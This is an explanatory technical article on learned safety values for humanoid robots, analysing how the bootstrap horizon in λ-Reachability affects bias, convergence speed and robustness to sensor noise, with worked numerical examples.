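# Bias and robustness in learned safety values: how noisy data and distribution shift affect the choice of bootstrap horizon

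## What a safety value is and how it is learned

A safety value is a number that predicts the worst safety violation a system will meet if it continues from its current state. Safety values have so far been used mainly in robotics, where a neural network learns to predict them from recordings of the robot operating. The bootstrap horizon is a training setting that sets how much of each training target comes from recorded data and how much from the network's own current estimate. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained safety values for a humanoid robot at several horizons and ended with an open problem: long horizons bring the learned value closer to the true one in the limit, but seemed to make it less robust to noisy readings from the physical robot. Whether this is a real trade-off depends on what "closer" and "robust" mean.

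### Signal, policy and value

Consider a humanoid robot walking across a flat floor. Someone pushes it, it staggers, and about a second later it lies on the ground. A safety signal, written ℓ, is a number measured at each moment that is positive when the system violates a constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For balance on the physical robot, Chen and colleagues computed it from the tilt ψ of the robot's body, which in degrees comes to

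ℓ = (ψ − 45) / 45.

The signal is −1 when the robot stands upright, 0 at a tilt of 45 degrees and +1 when it lies flat. (In simulation, the signal was the larger of this value and a second term for the height of the body.) Suppose six readings, a fifth of a second apart, show tilts of 4.5, 9, 18, 36, 54 and 90 degrees, and the robot stays on the floor afterwards. The signals are −0.9, −0.8, −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.0.

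At the second reading the signal is still −0.8, which looks comfortable, although the fall is already under way. The safety value closes this gap. It presupposes a policy, meaning the rule by which the robot's controller turns sensor readings into movements. Under a fixed policy, the safety value of the state xₜ at step t is the largest signal from that step onward:

V(xₜ) = sup { ℓ(xₖ) : k ≥ t }.

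The supremum, "sup", extends the maximum to sequences that never end. V is positive exactly when a violation is coming. When V is zero or negative, its size gives the margin, so V = −0.1 means the robot will lean to 40.5 degrees at worst. In the recorded fall, V is +1.0 in all six states, including the first, where the robot has barely begun to lean.

The value depends on the policy as well as the state. A positive V means that the policy being evaluated will fail from that state, though a different policy, such as one that takes a wide step to the side, might still recover. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of sets in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, where the states that one policy keeps safe are in general only a subset of those that some policy could keep safe.

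Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory from which safety values come, traditionally computes the larger of those sets. It solves a differential equation over a grid of states to find those from which a system can still avoid failure under any disturbance within a given bound. The grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 50 points along each axis, it has 125,000 cells in three dimensions and more than 15 billion in six. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), puts the practical limit at six dimensions, but observations in the simplest simulated humanoid task of Chen and colleagues contain 123 numbers. Researchers have therefore turned to training a network to estimate V from recorded runs, which doesn't require a grid.

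Reinforcement learning provides tools for learning a safety value, but its standard methods estimate the total reward a system will collect over time. A total is a poor measure of danger because a robot that wobbles harmlessly for an hour could accumulate a larger penalty than one that walks perfectly and then falls once. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that the classical update rules do not directly encode a maximum over time.

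### A recursion with too many solutions

The maximum does have one convenient property. The largest signal from now on is either the present signal or the largest signal from the next step on, so that

V(x) = max( ℓ(x), V(next state) ).

A model can therefore learn from a single recorded step. It takes ℓ from the data and uses its own current estimate at the next state for everything later. Using an estimate as part of a training target is called bootstrapping.

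The true safety value is not the only function that satisfies the recursion. Suppose the model estimates +5 in every state. The larger of 5 and any signal in the example is 5, so the equation holds everywhere and training leaves the estimate unchanged, even for a robot that never falls. An estimate of +6 everywhere also satisfies the equation. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) gave this counterexample, with the signs reversed, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. A contraction is an update that multiplies the largest gap between any two candidate functions by at most a fixed factor below 1, so repeating it leads to a single function, its fixed point, from any starting guess. The plain recursion is not a contraction, because it leaves the two false solutions one unit apart however many times it is repeated.

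The starting guess therefore matters a lot. Chen and colleagues warn that positive initial values can cause false alarms, which bootstrapping then spreads backward through the data. They initialize their networks to output −2 everywhere, below any signal the robot can produce.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, dealt with the problem at its root by changing the equation, and tested the result on simulated systems of up to 18 dimensions. Their discounted safety Bellman equation, here for a fixed policy, is

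V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ max( ℓ(x), V(next state) ),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, read γ as the probability that the episode continues; with probability 1 − γ it stops at once and only the present signal counts. The contraction is easy to check. Swapping one estimate of V(next state) for another changes the maximum by no more than the difference between the two, and the equation then multiplies that change by γ. The false +5 now drains away. For a robot that stands upright, with ℓ = −1 and γ = 0.9, it drops to 4.4 after one update and below zero after 18. With γ = 0.99 the same correction takes 179 updates.

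The new equation is stable, but its fixed point is no longer the true safety value. With γ = 0.9, working backwards from the floor through the recorded fall gives 0.92 at the fifth reading, 0.81 at the fourth and only 0.38 at the first, where the true value is 1.0. The error can only lower the value, making the state look safer than it is, because the equation mixes the worst future signal with a present signal that is never higher. Hsu and colleagues proved that their discounted equation for tasks in which the system must also reach a goal errs on the side of caution, and noted that the safety-only version lacks this guarantee.

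The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, which recovers the true value in the limit but weakens the contraction. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a balance between stability and accuracy, and avoids it by dividing time into slices and solving backwards from the last one. Solanki and colleagues object more strongly that discounted values of this kind do not accurately represent the true safe set. They replace the maximum with a sum of costs that accrue only inside the failure region. This makes the sign of the value exact, but every safe state has value zero, so the safety margin is lost.

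### Three kinds of training target

In practice a model moves its estimate part of the way towards a target y computed from the data:

V(xₜ) ← V(xₜ) + α [ yₜ − V(xₜ) ],

with a learning rate α. Leaving the discount aside, the targets differ in how many recorded signals they use before the model's estimate takes over. That number is the bootstrap horizon, n.

- One-step target (n = 1): yₜ = max( ℓₜ, V(xₜ₊₁) )
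- n-step target: yₜ = max( ℓₜ, ℓₜ₊₁, …, ℓₜ₊ₙ₋₁, V(xₜ₊ₙ) )
- Monte Carlo target: yₜ = the largest signal from step t to the end of the recording, with no bootstrapping

Chen and colleagues draw n at random for each target from a geometric distribution, but a fixed n is enough to show the mechanism. In this example, the model is a plain list with one entry per state, every entry starts at −2, and α = 1, so one update replaces each entry with its target. The last three columns give the estimates after that update.

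| State | Tilt | ℓ | True V | One-step | Three-step | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 4.5° | −0.9 | +1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| x₁ | 9° | −0.8 | +1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| x₂ | 18° | −0.6 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| x₃ | 36° | −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| x₄ | 54° | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| x₅ | 90° | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The one-step target has only reproduced the signal, so an alarm that triggers above zero would sound only after the robot is past 45 degrees. With the three-step target, the alarm sounds two readings earlier. The Monte Carlo target gives every state the correct value immediately.

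Bootstrapped targets improve with further updates because each update carries information about the fall another n steps back. With three-step targets, the whole list is correct after the second update. With one-step targets, the first state turns positive at the fifth update and reaches +1.0 at the sixth. The real robot runs at 50 control steps per second, so one-step targets would need about 50 updates for a fall that takes one second, even under these generous conditions. A neural network needs many more because each update changes its estimates only slightly.

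Monte Carlo targets look best here only because the recording is complete. If it stopped at x₃, the largest signal on record would be −0.2, and the Monte Carlo target would mark all four remaining states as safe. A model trained on other falls may already have a high estimate for a robot leaning at 36 degrees, and a bootstrapped target would pass that estimate back to x₂. Chen and colleagues give two further reasons for bootstrapping. Full recordings are costly to collect for complex robots, and a Monte Carlo target can't be computed until the run ends, which rules out learning while the system operates.

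### Bias, variance, slow convergence and robustness

A learned safety value can be wrong for several reasons that look alike on a scorecard and call for different cures.

Bias is error that remains on average no matter how many recordings go into the targets. Some of it is temporary. Early in training, the estimate at the next state is poor, and its error carries into every target that uses it. The part that matters for choosing the horizon is asymptotic bias, the gap between the fixed point and the true safety value under the training conditions. The gap between the 0.38 that the discounted equation yields and the true value of 1.0 is asymptotic bias, which neither more data nor more updates will remove.

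Variance is how much the targets for the same state differ from one another. Suppose a robot in state x₂ falls in one run out of four and otherwise catches itself without leaning any further. Its Monte Carlo target is +1.0 if it falls and −0.6 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.2. If a model is trained on only four such runs, their average will be positive about 26% of the time, so how the model classifies x₂ depends on luck. Long targets include more chance events than short ones and generally vary more.

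The example also shows a weakness of the average, which is negative even though a quarter of the runs end on the floor. Ganai and colleagues note that, for random systems in general, the expected worst signal is of little use when a constraint must never be violated. They describe an alternative, which is to train on a signal that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so that the learned value is the probability of a violation.

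Slow convergence causes error that further training would remove. After four one-step updates, the model still gives x₀ a value of −0.2. This false "safe" has the same practical effect as one caused by bias, but two more updates correct it. If an experiment stops every method after the same number of updates, slow convergence and bias can easily be confused.

A learned value is robust if its accuracy after training falls little under noise or distribution shift. Distribution shift is any difference between training and deployment in the sensor readings, the dynamics or the policy. For example, suppose a Monte Carlo value learned in a simulator correctly assigns +1.0 to x₁. If the real floor has more grip than the simulated one, the robot may recover from the same lean, and the value then gives a false alarm. If the real tilt sensor reads ten degrees too low, the model receives the readings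 of a steadier robot and may not raise an alarm.

This is consistent with describing Monte Carlo targets as unbiased, which means that they are correct on average for the simulator, policy and sensors used in training. It does not guarantee that they are correct in deployment. On a real robot, a biased value can be more accurate than an unbiased one if the unbiased one depends on details of the simulator that differ from reality.

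### What the values are for, and what errors cost

The simplest use of a safety value is as a monitor. Chen and colleagues had their robot's headlight turn red as soon as the value predicted a violation. A safety filter also acts on the prediction. A task controller runs the machine until the value nears a threshold, and then a cautious controller takes over. Other systems use the size of the margin to decide when to start a recovery policy, such as one that braces for a fall.

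In all three, a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. In a miss, a state heading for a violation gets a safe value, so the monitor gives no warning and the filter does not intervene while the robot falls, perhaps onto someone. A false alarm stops a robot that would have been fine. The miss rate is the share of states heading for a violation that get a safe value. Chen and colleagues call it the false positive rate because they count "safe" as the positive result. In the table above, it is four in six for the one-step target, two in six for the three-step target and zero for Monte Carlo.

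False alarms also cause problems. Rao and colleagues describe the jittery interventions that result when a task controller keeps pushing against the boundary and a filter keeps pulling it back. Most designers would still accept many needless stops to avoid one serious fall, but learned values do not automatically err on the side of caution. When Hsu and colleagues compared predictions with what their learned policies did, false predictions of success exceeded false predictions of failure in every task they reported: 7.9% against 2.5% for a simulated car with a wide turning circle, 20% against 4% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% against 6.7% for a pursuit game between two cars.

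They did not rely on the learned value alone. Before accepting an action, they simulated the learned policy forward from the resulting state and checked whether it succeeded. This reduced false successes to zero for the car, but it requires an accurate simulator while the machine is running.

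## How the horizon sets the bias

λ-Reachability, a method from Chen and colleagues, draws a bootstrap horizon for each training target, and a parameter λ sets the average length of these horizons. The method adapts TD(λ), a standard algorithm for predicting rewards that blends short and long targets in a similar way. For a single hazard at a known distance, the fixed point of λ-Reachability has an exact formula, so one can calculate the asymptotic bias at each horizon.

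### Building the target

For a recorded state xₜ, the algorithm goes through four steps.

1. It draws a horizon n from a geometric distribution, in which the probability of n is (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. The mean is 1/(1 − λ) steps.
2. It takes the largest of the n recorded signals ℓₜ, …, ℓₜ₊ₙ₋₁.
3. It keeps the model's own estimate V(xₜ₊ₙ) with probability δⁿ. Otherwise it replaces the estimate with a number too low to affect a maximum, −1,000,000 in the published settings.
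4. The target is the larger of the results of steps 2 and 3.

At state x₁ of the recorded fall, the robot leans at 9 degrees. For a draw of n = 3, the recorded signals are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, so the largest is −0.2. If the model already gives x₄ its correct value of +1.0, the target is +1.0 when the algorithm keeps that estimate and −0.2 when it drops it. Chen and colleagues use δ = 0.99, so the algorithm keeps the estimate with probability 0.99³, or 97%, and the average target for this draw is 0.96. With n = 5, the recorded signals include the one at the floor, where ℓ = +1.0, so dropping the estimate doesn't change the target.

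The random dropping replaces the discount factor. When λ = 0, every draw is n = 1, and the average target is

(1 − δ) ℓ(x) + δ max( ℓ(x), V(next state) ).

The λ = 0 case is the discounted safety Bellman equation of Fisac and colleagues with δ in place of γ. Chen and colleagues' description of it as the one-step target with γ = 1 is exact only if δ is also 1. At their setting of δ = 0.99, it has the same fixed point as their discounted baseline once the baseline's γ, which starts at 0.9 and rises during training, reaches 0.99. The two also scored almost the same in their simulations.

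### Why training converges, and to what

The update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1. Suppose someone swaps one candidate value function for another. The recorded signals stay the same, so the swap can change a target only when the algorithm keeps the bootstrapped estimate, which happens with probability δⁿ. Taking a maximum never enlarges a difference. On average over the draws of n, then, the largest gap between the two candidates shrinks by at least the factor

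ρ = E[δⁿ] = (1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ).

This number is also the average probability that a target uses the model's estimate. With δ = 0.99, it is 0.99 at λ = 0, 0.98 at λ = 0.5, 0.83 at λ = 0.95 and 0.50 at λ = 0.99.

The method is attractive because a higher λ, unlike a higher γ, improves both the accuracy of the fixed point and the contraction, since longer draws rely less on the model's estimate. The drawback is that every target depends on a longer stretch of recorded data.

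To show that the fixed point approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1, Chen and colleagues squeeze it between two bounds.

The upper bound comes from applying the update to the true value. If the algorithm keeps the estimate, the target is V(xₜ), because the worst signal from now on is either among the next n signals or after them. If the algorithm drops the estimate, the target is the largest of the n recorded signals, which can't exceed V(xₜ). One update therefore leaves the true value unchanged or lowers it. A lower function also produces lower targets, so repeating the update can only lower the function further until it settles at the fixed point, which must lie at or below the true value.

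A target is never smaller than the largest recorded signal it contains, so the fixed point has a lower bound equal to the average of that maximum over the draws of n. As λ approaches 1, the probability that n exceeds any given number of steps also approaches 1, so the recorded stretch almost always includes the worst signal or one arbitrarily close to it. The lower bound therefore approaches the upper bound, and so does the fixed point between them.

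This holds for each state separately. A more distant hazard needs a λ closer to 1, so no single λ below 1 is accurate for hazards at every distance.

The proof also assumes that each state has only one possible future. This is true of a deterministic system under a deterministic policy, but not of a robot on an uneven floor that someone may push. For example, a robot leaning at 36 degrees (ℓ = −0.2) might straighten to 18 degrees, from where it falls in one run out of four and otherwise leans no further, for an average worst signal of −0.2. A one-step target for the 36-degree state takes the larger of that state's own signal and this average. Both are −0.2, so the state counts as safe. A Monte Carlo target takes the maximum within each run before averaging. The maximum is +1.0 in one run out of four and −0.2 in the other three, for an average of +0.1, so the state counts as unsafe.

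Both answers are computed correctly. They differ because the average of a maximum is not generally equal to the maximum of the averages, although the equivalent rule does hold for sums. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noticed this when they trained controllers with random actions. They therefore defined their value as a nest of averages and maxima, one pair per step, so that the one-step recursion holds by definition. Under that definition, −0.2 is the right answer for the leaning robot. If the designer wants the expected worst signal instead, one-step targets are biased towards "safe" in random systems even with δ = 1, and more training does not remove the bias.

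### One hazard, k steps ahead

The simplest case for measuring the bias at an ordinary choice of λ is one trajectory with one hazard. The signal is −1 until the violation, k steps ahead, where it peaks at +1. The true safety value is +1 at every state on the way. The fixed point lies between −1 and +1, so we can write it as V = 2v − 1, where v runs from 0 (no trace of the hazard) to 1 (the full true value).

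A target for the state k steps before the hazard can pick up the danger in two ways. If the draw n is larger than k, the recorded signals include the violation itself. This happens with probability λᵏ, and nothing is lost. If n is k or less, the target depends on the model's estimate n steps later, which survives with probability δⁿ. Together,

vₖ = λᵏ + Σ (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ δⁿ vₖ₋ₙ, summed over n = 1 to k, with v₀ = 1.

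To solve this, think of news of the hazard as reaching the present state through a chain of hops. Each hop that ends in a bootstrapped estimate costs a factor of δ for every step it covers. The final hop, which passes over the hazard, costs nothing because it reads the violation directly from the recording. Geometric draws have no memory, so each step along the way is the end of a hop with probability 1 − λ, whatever came before. The free stretch next to the hazard therefore has a length of at least r steps with probability λʳ, for any r up to k. Averaging δ to the power of the remaining steps over all possible free stretches gives

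v = [ λ(1 − δ)λᵏ − δ(1 − λ)δᵏ ] / (λ − δ),

or, when λ and δ are equal, v = δᵏ[1 + k(1 − δ)].

The table applies the formula with δ = 0.99. An alarm sounds when V is above zero, which means v is above 0.5. The last column converts steps to seconds at the real robot's rate of 50 control steps per second.

| λ | Mean horizon | ρ | v at k = 100 | V at k = 100 | Alarm reaches back | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
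| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | −0.27 | 68 steps | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.37 | −0.26 | 69 steps | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 89 steps | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.73 | +0.46 | 166 steps | 3.3 |

For a hazard 100 steps away, only λ = 0.99 gives a warning. Its estimate of +0.46 is still far below the true value of +1, so a system that uses the value to judge severity would underestimate the hazard.

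The mean horizon is a poor predictor of how far back from the hazard the alarm reaches at the fixed point. With λ = 0, each target contains one recorded signal, yet the alarm reaches back 68 steps because bootstrapping passes the danger from state to state and loses only 1% each time. The free stretch accounts for the extra reach at higher λ. Its average length far from the hazard is λ/(1 − λ), or 0, 1, 19 and 99 steps for the four settings, and the alarm reaches back further by almost exactly these amounts. Almost all of the gain therefore comes at values of λ close to 1, and going from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 adds only about one step.

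Exchanging λ and δ in the formula leaves v unchanged, so in this example the two parameters affect accuracy in exactly the same way, although Chen and colleagues present δ as securing stable training and λ as securing accuracy. With one-step targets and δ = 0.999, the alarm would reach back 692 steps. The parameters do affect the contraction differently. The same settings give ρ = 0.999, so training would correct a wrong starting guess very slowly, and at δ = 1 the false solutions of the plain recursion return.

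The reach also depends on the violation's severity. If the robot tips to at most 54 degrees, the worst signal is +0.2 instead of +1, and the alarm needs v above 0.83. One-step targets then give 18 steps of warning, and λ = 0.99 gives 72. A mild violation after a long calm period is the hardest kind to predict, because the calm signals offset it.

In every case the error makes the state look safer than it is, because the upper bound in the squeeze argument applies to any single trajectory, not only to this example. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same decay in the task of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. Success k steps away contributes to the value with a weight of γᵏ, so a long but reliable route looks unpromising, and the paper introduces a correction factor to compensate. Without that correction,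 the value errs toward caution, the opposite of a safety value's error, because it discounts a good outcome rather than a bad one.

The bias in the sign comes from how these equations discount. Both the random dropping and the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues blend a future violation with the safe signals before it, and with enough safe signals the blended value will indicate safety despite the violation. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, prove that a contraction can keep the sign exact. Their formulation shrinks the future signal with distance and blends nothing into it. For the single hazard, with a factor of 0.99 per step, the value at k = 100 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ +0.37, which is small but still indicates a violation. So and Fan also discount the constraint this way, with a factor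 of 0.97.

The sign is exact, but the margin disappears. In a system that runs forever, the value of a calm future also shrinks towards zero, so all safe states end up with the value 0. A hazard 500 steps away has a value of +0.007. That sign is correct, but a neural network would have to be accurate to the third decimal place to reproduce it.

### What finite recordings take back

The theory allows horizons of any length, but recordings are finite. Chen and colleagues therefore draw the horizon n from a truncated geometric distribution, which excludes horizons longer than the rest of the recording or longer than 200 steps. They rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. They acknowledge that truncation can bias the result and leave the size of the bias to future work.

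In the single-hazard example with λ = 0.99, capping the horizon at 200 steps lowers its mean from 100 steps to 69. With the capped draws, the same recursion gives v = 0.68 at 100 steps instead of 0.73, and the alarm reaches back 138 steps instead of 166. A cap of 50 would shorten the reach to a little over 80 steps. In simulation, Chen and colleagues found that caps of 50, 100 and 200 made little difference to their scores, which suggests that most violations in their data came soon after the disturbance.

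The proof also relies on the draw growing without bound as λ approaches 1, which truncation prevents. The capped draw instead becomes uniform between 1 and 200, with a mean of about 100. For the hazard 100 steps away, v then levels off at 0.78. To bring v closer to 1, the designer would have to raise the cap and collect longer recordings, or raise δ.

The worst case is a recording that stops at the moment of the violation, as it does in many simulators when a robot falls. A target with horizon n contains the signals up to step t + n − 1, and t + n can't go beyond the last recorded step, so no target includes the signal of the violation. The danger can enter only through the model's estimate at the final state, each hop multiplies it by δ, and v comes out as δᵏ for every λ. A long horizon then has no advantage, and it becomes a disadvantage if the model never learns a good estimate for the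 final state, which can happen because the sampling rule provides no target there. Continuing the recording for a while after the fall solves this, because the data then include steps where the robot is lying on the floor.

### Slow learning that looks like bias

This analysis describes the values training would reach with unlimited updates. Actual training stops much earlier, and an undertrained model can also assign a safe value to a doomed state.

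This is likely because every estimate starts at −2, so the model has to learn each danger from the data, and what it learns spreads backward from the violation. Chen and colleagues also train two networks and bootstrap from the lower of their two estimates, again to stop false alarms from spreading. They call these choices conservative, but for someone who depends on the alarm they are the opposite, because both lean towards "safe" while the estimates are still uncertain.

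How fast information about a hazard reaches earlier states depends on the target network, a slowly changing copy of the model that supplies the bootstrapped estimates. Training against this copy is more stable than training against a model that changes with every update. At each refresh, the copy moves a fraction τ of the way towards the current model, so it takes about 1/τ refreshes, or one time constant, to absorb most of a change. With one-step targets, a state's value can reflect a hazard only after the copy has absorbed the change in the next state's value. Information about the hazard therefore moves back by roughly one state per time constant.

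The published settings allow a rough estimate of how far it gets, though Chen and colleagues don't report one. In the simulation experiments, they refreshed the copy every 10 steps of a 2,000-step training run with τ = 0.05, which makes 200 refreshes, or 10 time constants. For the values they tested on the physical robot, they refreshed it at each of 10,000 steps with τ = 0.005, which makes 50 time constants.

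By this estimate, one-step targets had time in simulation to carry an alarm back about 10 states, or a fifth of a second at the real robot's control rate, although at their fixed point it would reach back 68. With λ = 0.5, an alarm moves back two states per time constant, so it would have reached back about 20 states, compared with 69 at the fixed point. Both models would have been far from convergence. With λ = 0.95 or 0.99, a single target covers 20 or 100 steps on average, so the training time was ample. In the longer runs for the physical robot, one-step targets could cover about 50 states, close to their limit, and λ = 0.5 could cover all of its 69. The effective look-ahead of a learned value is at most the shorter of the distance covered during training and the distance at the fixed point. In simulation, training time seems to have limited the short-horizon models far more than asymptotic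 bias did.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A neural network that learns to rate one posture as dangerous also rates similar postures as more dangerous, so high danger ratings may spread faster than one state at a time. Imperfect fitting at each stage would slow that spread. For the physical robot, Chen and colleagues also added penalties to the λ-Reachability training, including one for predicting the wrong sign, so the fixed-point formula applies only loosely to those models.

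Chen and colleagues' results help distinguish the effects of asymptotic bias from those of slow learning. Without the cap on n, a model with λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5 would have the same fixed point for a single hazard as one with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. The cap makes the first model somewhat more biased, with an alarm that reaches back 57 steps instead of 69. But its long draws take violations directly from the recording, so it hardly depends on the target network. In simulation on a flat floor, it had a miss rate of 18%, compared with 32% for the model with short draws. This is the order expected from slow learning, whereas asymptotic bias would produce the reverse.

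These two kinds of error are easier to separate in ordinary reinforcement learning. When the data come from the policy being evaluated and the model can represent any value function, targets of every length have the same fixed point. *SACn* (2025), which trains a standard control algorithm on multi-step targets, accordingly describes bootstrapping bias as lasting until the value estimate converges. In λ-Reachability, however, the horizon changes both the speed of learning and the fixed point.

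Imperfect fitting adds a further error, because a network never matches its targets exactly and bootstrapping feeds the mismatch into the next round of targets. If the mismatch is at most ε in any state, the final error relative to the fixed point can be as large as ε/(1 − ρ), which is ε(1 − λδ)/(1 − δ) for λ-Reachability. With δ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100 at λ = 0, about 50 at λ = 0.5, 6 at λ = 0.95 and 2 at λ = 0.99. A fitting error of 0.01 could therefore grow to 1.0 under one-step targets, enough to raise an upright robot's value from −1 to an alarm threshold of 0, but only to 0.02 at the longest horizon, λ = 0.99. These are worst cases, and errors in different states may partly cancel.

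*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) derives the corresponding result for sums of rewards. Targets that cover h steps reduce the multiplier from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ), which is up to h times smaller when γ is close to 1. Experiments in the same setting, reported in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), support the idea that errors build up over distance. They compare 1-step and 64-step targets on a puzzle that takes 256 to 4,096 moves to solve. The study measures error against the true values as well as the training targets, since a model can fit its targets and still be wrong. One-step learning produced high errors against the true values, and no choice of its other settings let it handle a long puzzle. The size of the effect may not carry over to safety values, because the agent in that study also has to choose its moves, whereas learning a safety value for a fixed policy involves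 only prediction.

Theorists have not yet settled how much bootstrapping is best, even for rewards. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) cites this question as one of four major open problems in the field. It also bounds the error after a finite number of updates as an explicit function of n and λ. The bounds rest on a general analysis of contractions. The λ-Reachability update is a contraction, so a similar bound may be possible for safety values.

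### Earlier multi-step safety targets

One-step targets have been the norm for learned safety values, but at least two papers from 2023 used longer targets, contrary to Chen and colleagues' statement that all existing work uses one-step targets. Among the one-step methods, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a predictor of violations by comparing an indicator for a violation now with γ times the prediction at the next state. Rao and colleagues also build on the one-step discounted equation.

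In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, Serlin and colleagues (2023) wanted a function that a safety filter could use to correct a controller's actions, and proved that the safety value of any fixed policy is suitable in theory. To learn this value, they ran the policy for a period T and stored each run's starting state, largest safety signal and final state. The training target was the larger of the stored maximum and the model's estimate at the final state. This is an n-step target with a fixed horizon, and they used it three years before λ-Reachability. They trained filters this way for a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables and for a pair of real drones that had to avoid a walking robot.

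They also found that the plain recursion has false solutions, so they added a discount and gradually lowered its rate to zero. Unlike the discount of Chen and colleagues, theirs applies to every moment, including those in the recorded stretch. For the single hazard, v therefore decays exponentially with the time to the violation, at the same speed whether T is short or long. A longer rollout passes information about the hazard to earlier states sooner, but the fixed point changes only when the discount rate falls. In λ-Reachability, a longer horizon does reduce the bias, because the recorded stretch is exempt from the discount.

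So and Fan used a method closer to the random horizons of λ-Reachability. Their algorithm, EFPPO, trains a controller to reach and hold a goal without violating a constraint. Its value function is the larger of the worst future constraint signal and the amount by which the remaining cost exceeds a budget. To judge which actions were better than expected, they adapted generalized advantage estimation, a standard technique that averages estimates over many horizons with geometrically decreasing weights. The distribution of n in λ-Reachability has the same shape, but Chen and colleagues draw one horizon per target instead of averaging. So and Fan used the averaged estimates to improve the controller, then trained the value function further on the finished controller with its randomness switched off.

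Multi-step maxima and geometric weights were both in use before 2026. Chen and colleagues added random dropping of the bootstrapped estimate, which keeps the update a contraction without discounting the recorded signals. They also compared several values of λ on the same task.

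## What noise does to short and long targets

The bias calculations for λ-Reachability assume clean recordings. Real recordings contain errors, and how these affect the choice of horizon depends on where they occur. Errors in the safety signal raise the learned value, especially with long horizons. Missing or inaccurate observations can make two different physical situations look the same to the network, which harms short horizons most.

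### Noisy signals cause false alarms

Suppose a humanoid robot holds a steady lean of 41 degrees while it reaches for an object, and its tilt sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The lean never passes the 45-degree limit, so the true safety value is negative. But the highest of 200 readings, or four seconds' worth, averages about 46.5 degrees. A Monte Carlo target built from those readings is usually positive and marks a safe state as unsafe. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because the maximum of each one is biased upward.

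If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the highest of 2 readings is on average 0.56σ above the true signal. This average excess grows to 1.87σ for 20 readings, 2.51σ for 100 and 2.75σ for 200.

A one-step target contains only one recorded signal, but it doesn't escape the bias, because repeated backups take maxima too. Take a robot whose true signal is constant at 0, let ε be the sensor error, and set λ = 0. The fixed point then satisfies

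V = δ E[ max(ε, V) ].

Each backup raises V by the average amount the error exceeds V. Randomly dropping the bootstrapped estimate then shrinks the result. With δ = 0.99, the shrinkage is 1% and the two effects balance at V ≈ 1.72σ.

Longer horizons raise the excess further, though by less than you might expect from their length. The table gives the fixed points for δ = 0.99 with no cap on the horizon, and what they mean for the robot that leans at 41 degrees.

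| Target | Excess over the true value | Estimated worst tilt |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1.72σ | 44.4° |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.86σ | 44.7° |
| λ = 0.95 | 2.28σ | 45.6° |
| λ = 0.99 | 2.60σ | 46.2° |
| Monte Carlo, 200 readings | 2.75σ | 46.5° |

Short horizons do better here because the model averages many noisy targets at each state, which removes part of the noise before the average enters the next maximum. The bias also takes time to build up in short-horizon models. From a low starting value, ten one-step backups bring it to only about 1.2σ.

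For an upright robot with a signal near −1, a 2-degree error is harmless at every horizon. Isolated glitches are more dangerous. If one reading in a hundred wrongly shows the robot flat on the floor (one glitch every two seconds at 50 readings a second), the fixed point is +0.5 at λ = 0.99 and just above zero at λ = 0, so both models raise a false alarm. With one glitch in a thousand readings, the fixed points are −0.65 and −0.82, and neither model raises an alarm.

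Errors that persist from one reading to the next inflate the maximum less than independent errors do, because 200 readings then contain fewer chances of a large error. If each error lasts about 20 readings, the excess is close to 1.54σ, the value for ten independent readings. A constant offset, such as one from a badly mounted sensor, shifts the targets equally at every horizon.

Chen and colleagues computed their training signals in a simulator, which provides the robot's exact tilt, so this bias did not enter their targets. It matters when training on logs from a physical machine. Sensor noise that appears only in deployment, after the value has been learned, is a separate problem because it cannot change the targets.

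### Why the lower of two estimates leans towards "safe"

A network's own errors can also push a safety value upward. For a robot standing still, the bootstrapped estimate is close to the recorded signal. The maximum keeps the estimate if it is too high but replaces it with the signal if it is too low, so the errors no longer cancel out and false alarms spread to earlier steps in the data.

To stop this, Chen and colleagues bootstrap from the lower estimate of two value networks, or critics, though the value they report is the mean of the two. The technique comes from TD3, an algorithm for maximizing rewards. A policy trained to maximize rewards favours actions whose value the critic overestimates, so taking the lower estimate is cautious in that setting, but it is incautious for a safety value.

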